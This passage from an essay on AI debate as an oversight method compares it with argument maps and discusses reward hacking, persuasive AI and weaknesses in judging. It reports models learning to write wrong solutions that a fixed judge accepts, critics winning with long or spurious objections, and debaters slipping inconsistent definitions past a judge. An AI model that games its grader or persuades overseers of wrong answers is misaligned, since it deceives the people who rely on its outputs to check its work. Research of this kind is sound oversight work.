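These experiments used models without further training, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller model as a fixed judge. When the judge graded answers on its own, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its score kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. When the model also learned to act as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and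 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues got this result only by limiting the critic's length, with limits of up to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. They think that without such restrictions "hacking the judge is probably the default result". However, a word limit may not leave the critic room to explain a real but complicated flaw. They also describe a similar experiment in which Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

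When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to fool it faster, but letting the model answer its critic offset this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than they were for Elasky and colleagues, who tested models without training them.

The judge in these experiments ruled only on whether the final answer was right. A solution with a correct answer would win even if its argument was bad, and a critic would gain nothing by exposing the flaw.

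### Why a convinced judge is weak evidence

AI systems are also becoming very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems reliably out-persuaded the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

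An AI system can win such a contest without being right. Suppose half of the answers it defends are wrong, and a judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 73% of the answers she accepts are right. If a more persuasive system gets her to accept 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, she accepts more answers, but only 53% of them are right, barely more than the 50% she would get by accepting answers at random.

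In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent argues against the wrong answers, which should cancel some of this effect. But the researchers found that the AI's advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it only when it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. Two debaters supplying information at the AI's usual rate would give the judge twice as much to check, so the 100-word and 150-word limits in the debate experiments are probably necessary for human judges too.

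### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

AI debate and argument maps both split an argument into claims small enough for someone to assess, and attach each objection to the claim it disputes. AI debate also avoids two problems that stopped most mapping platforms. Developers can train models to use any format, so nobody has to recruit writers or wait for an opponent. The judge's verdict gives both sides a reason to answer each other, which visitors to a public website usually lack.

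Training a model on a judge's verdicts creates a problem that argument maps don't have. The model practises on the same judge thousands of times, and training adjusts its habits after each result. If the judge has a regular weakness, such as a preference for long answers, the model is likely to learn to exploit it. Someone who writes on Kialo may exaggerate to win votes, but doesn't get this kind of practice. Models that draw or score argument maps also make mistakes, but nobody has trained them to get those mistakes past a particular reader.

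A judge who sees only one path can also miss flaws that a reader of the whole map might notice. Buhl and colleagues worry that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims. One branch might show that the bridge is safe for cars while another assumes that it is safe for buses, and each would look fine on its own. Questioning saved copies of the debaters would help, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this.

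Finally, the debate has to narrow to a question the judge can settle, such as whether page 14 of a report names the girder. The choice between the bridge and the school may depend on how much a small risk of collapse matters compared with a leaking classroom, and more rounds of debate wouldn't turn that into a question of fact. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions of value from their safety case. The experiments by Elasky and by Kenton used only programming, logic and mathematics, where a computer could check who was right, and Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that their findings carry over to less checkable subjects.
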